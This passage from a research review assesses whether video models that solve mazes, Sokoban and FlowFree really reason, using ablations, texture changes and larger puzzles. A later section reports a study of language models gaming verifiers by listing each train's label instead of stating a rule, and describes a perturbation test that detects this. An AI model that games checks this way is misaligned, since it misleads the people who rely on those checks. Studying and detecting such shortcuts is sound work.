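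The small drop in performance when the input is flipped suggests that the model responds to the picture rather than giving a stock answer to the wording. It is weaker evidence of transfer to new kinds of puzzle, because the mirror image of a randomly generated maze is usually another maze of the same kind.

A separate training experiment suggests that the large losses from removing or corrupting the intermediate images may not show that the model reasons with them. When Xu and colleagues trained the same model with meaningless placeholders instead of intermediate text, it scored 0.629, only 0.009 below the original. Removing the text at test time, from a model trained to expect it, lowered the score by 0.105. Most of that loss probably came from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing information, and the same may be true of the images.

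A model trained with one image instead of several scored 0.527, a drop of 0.111, while removing the intermediate images at test time lowered the score by 0.539. The images help, but probably much less than the test-time drop suggests. Xu and colleagues also say that replacing intermediate images can change the final answer in a predictable way. This is better evidence that the model uses the images' content, because confusion alone would lower the score without changing the answer predictably.

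A similar test would work on a model that generates video frame by frame. A researcher could stop a Sokoban clip halfway, move a box to another cell in the recent frames, and let the model continue. If the worker goes to the box's new position, the model is using the state on the screen. If the worker continues as though the box had never moved, the model is probably following a plan it formed earlier. This test does not work on a jointly generated clip, because all its frames develop at the same time.

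### New textures

Another approach is to change something that shouldn't affect the solution. Liu and colleagues tested their models on puzzles with the same rules but new visual textures. The table gives the percentage of exact matches with the stored solution. Where it shows two figures, each is for a different new texture.

| Puzzle | SFT, familiar texture | SFT, new textures | Reinforcement learning, familiar texture | Reinforcement learning, new textures |
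|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3 | 1.4 and 23.6 | 61.1 | 31.9 |
| Irregular maze | 56.9 | 22.2 and 15.3 | 47.9 | 12.3 |
| 3D maze | 65.3 | 43.1 and 50.0 | 94.4 | 79.2 |
| Trapfield | 38.9 | 9.7 and 0.0 | 90.3 | 0.0 |
| Sokoban | 4.2 | 0.0 and 1.4 | 30.6 | 0.0 |

The last column has one figure per puzzle because the paper gives identical results for the two new textures on all five puzzles and all four measures. This is very unlikely to be chance, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. The rows for the original, untrained model also appear to contain an error, because its scores for 3D mazes, Sokoban and Trapfield on the familiar texture match those for different puzzles in the paper's main results. This second error does not affect the table above, but it makes some of the gains listed in the paper unreliable.

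Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the model attend to a maze's structure rather than its surface. The 3D mazes support this, since the model kept most of its success there, but the Trapfield results contradict it. With the new texture, exact matches fell from 90.3 percent to zero, and the share of clips that reached the goal fell from 100 to 1.4 percent. The SFT model still reached the goal in 38.9 percent of clips on one of the new textures.

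The Trapfield collapse could be a perception failure, since a model that cannot tell the traps from the floor will fail even if it can plan a route. The object tracker may also have trouble with an unfamiliar picture. Whatever the cause, the model's skill depended on how the training puzzles looked.

Liu and colleagues trained a model only on easy puzzles. On Trapfield, it then matched the stored path in 79.2 percent of easy puzzles, 100 percent of medium ones and 75.9 percent of hard ones. Its Sokoban score, however, fell from 75.0 percent on easy levels to 4.2 percent on hard ones. Transfer between different kinds of maze was also poor. A model trained on 3D mazes matched the best path in 94.4 percent of new 3D mazes, but in none of the regular ones.

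On Trapfield, the model handled harder layouts but failed when the texture changed, so describing it as either "reasoning" or "memorising" is too simple. Anyone claiming that a model generalises needs to say what kind of change it can handle.

### Larger puzzles and unfamiliar tasks

The best evidence of transfer comes from larger puzzles. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on Sokoban levels with up to three boxes and FlowFree boards of up to 8×8 cells, then tested the models on 100 puzzles of each larger size. The table gives strict success rates in percent.

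| How the model generates frames | Sokoban, 4 boxes | Sokoban, 5 boxes | FlowFree, 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 32 at a time | 23 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 at a time | 51 | 37 | 32 |
| 4 at a time, after corrective fine-tuning | 74 | 54 | 38 |

The best model trained only on levels with at most three boxes, yet it solved more than half of the five-box levels using only legal moves. It therefore cannot have copied a whole solution from its training videos. It may have combined familiar steps, such as pushing one box into place at a time, but combining known steps to solve a new problem is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. The group's conclusion that the model learned transferable rules seems justified for these puzzles.

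The comparison with joint generation is less fair. In the main experiments, the joint model generated clips as long as the longest training video, but the 9×9 FlowFree solutions are longer. If this test used the same clip length, the joint model could not have shown a complete solution at the training pace, regardless of its reasoning ability.

Transfer to new layouts in the robot tasks was weaker. The model that generates 32 frames at a time solved 36 percent of block-stacking puzzles in a new arrangement, compared with 14 percent for joint generation. On a version of the Tower of Hanoi with four pads instead of three, the rates were 18 and 16 percent, respectively. Corrective fine-tuning slightly lowered the scores on both tasks, which the group attributes to more visual defects.

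Zhu and colleagues report a score of 60.2 on unfamiliar VBVR tasks, which reflects a broader kind of transfer. CogVideoX1.5 scored 26.2. It is not the model they started from, but the two may have been about equally good before any puzzle training. On Xu and colleagues' related benchmark, Zhu and colleagues' base model scored 0.094 and CogVideoX1.5 scored 0.085. Training therefore seems likely to have produced much of the gain, but most of that may be due to SFT.

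The pattern of the gains also raises doubts about what transferred. On tasks that require knowledge, such as what icons mean or how physical objects behave, the model scored 62.0, compared with 23.5 for CogVideoX1.5. Training on mazes and box puzzles probably taught it little about either. It may instead have learned to keep the scene steady and follow instructions more exactly, which can earn partial credit on many tasks. The share of fully correct clips would help test this explanation.

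### Language models that list the answers

Language models can also give answers that pass every check without learning what the task was meant to teach. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a model sees descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to find the rule behind the labels. A correct rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the label of each train, such as train 0 is eastbound and train 1 is westbound. A verifier that checks only whether the answer gives the right label for each train accepts both the rule and the list.

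To detect the lists, the group checks each answer twice, first on the original trains and then on the same trains with only their names changed. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. The group calls this isomorphic perturbation testing and counts an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

GPT-5 nano produced shortcuts on 368 of 1,000 tasks, and GPT-5 on four. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Models not trained on verifiers' verdicts produced none. But the commercial models' training methods are presumed, and two Olmo 3 models that were trained on such verdicts also produced no shortcuts.

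The group got clearer evidence about the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the rewards from the two checks began to diverge around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the verifier that renamed the trains, the two rewards stayed almost equal. Training with the weak check was therefore enough to produce the shortcut, at least in this model.

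Researchers disagree about where such shortcuts come from. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which models inherit them from earlier training and another in which reinforcement learning amplifies them. The jointly generated Sokoban clips show that SFT alone can teach a video model to produce correct endings with illegal moves, so developers should test for shortcuts before and after reinforcement learning.

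The train test has to be adapted for video. The answer in the train test is a general rule, which a program can apply again to renamed trains, but a maze clip solves only one maze. If a researcher mirrors both the maze and the clip, the path is still valid, whether the model reasoned or copied it. The researcher instead has to give the model the altered puzzle and have it generate a new clip.

For a FlowFree board, the researcher could swap red and blue, which changes only the colours of the solution. For a maze, the researcher could mirror the picture or change its texture. The useful measure is the change in success rate between the two versions, because a single failure could be bad luck. Even with 100 puzzles in each version, a drop from 60 to 50 percent could easily be chance. The altered puzzles also have to look different from the training puzzles in some way. Zhu and colleagues already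 varied the colours in their training set to discourage reliance on appearance, so swapping familiar colours would be an easy test for their model.

A large drop would show that the model relies on something irrelevant to the solution, but not whether it misread the picture or failed to plan. The researcher could test this by asking the model to mark the walls, traps and goal in the altered puzzle before solving it. If it marks them correctly and still cannot find a route, misreading is a less likely explanation.

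*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also recommends auditing the verifier before training. Such an audit complements tests on altered puzzles, but it cannot show how a model produced a correct answer.
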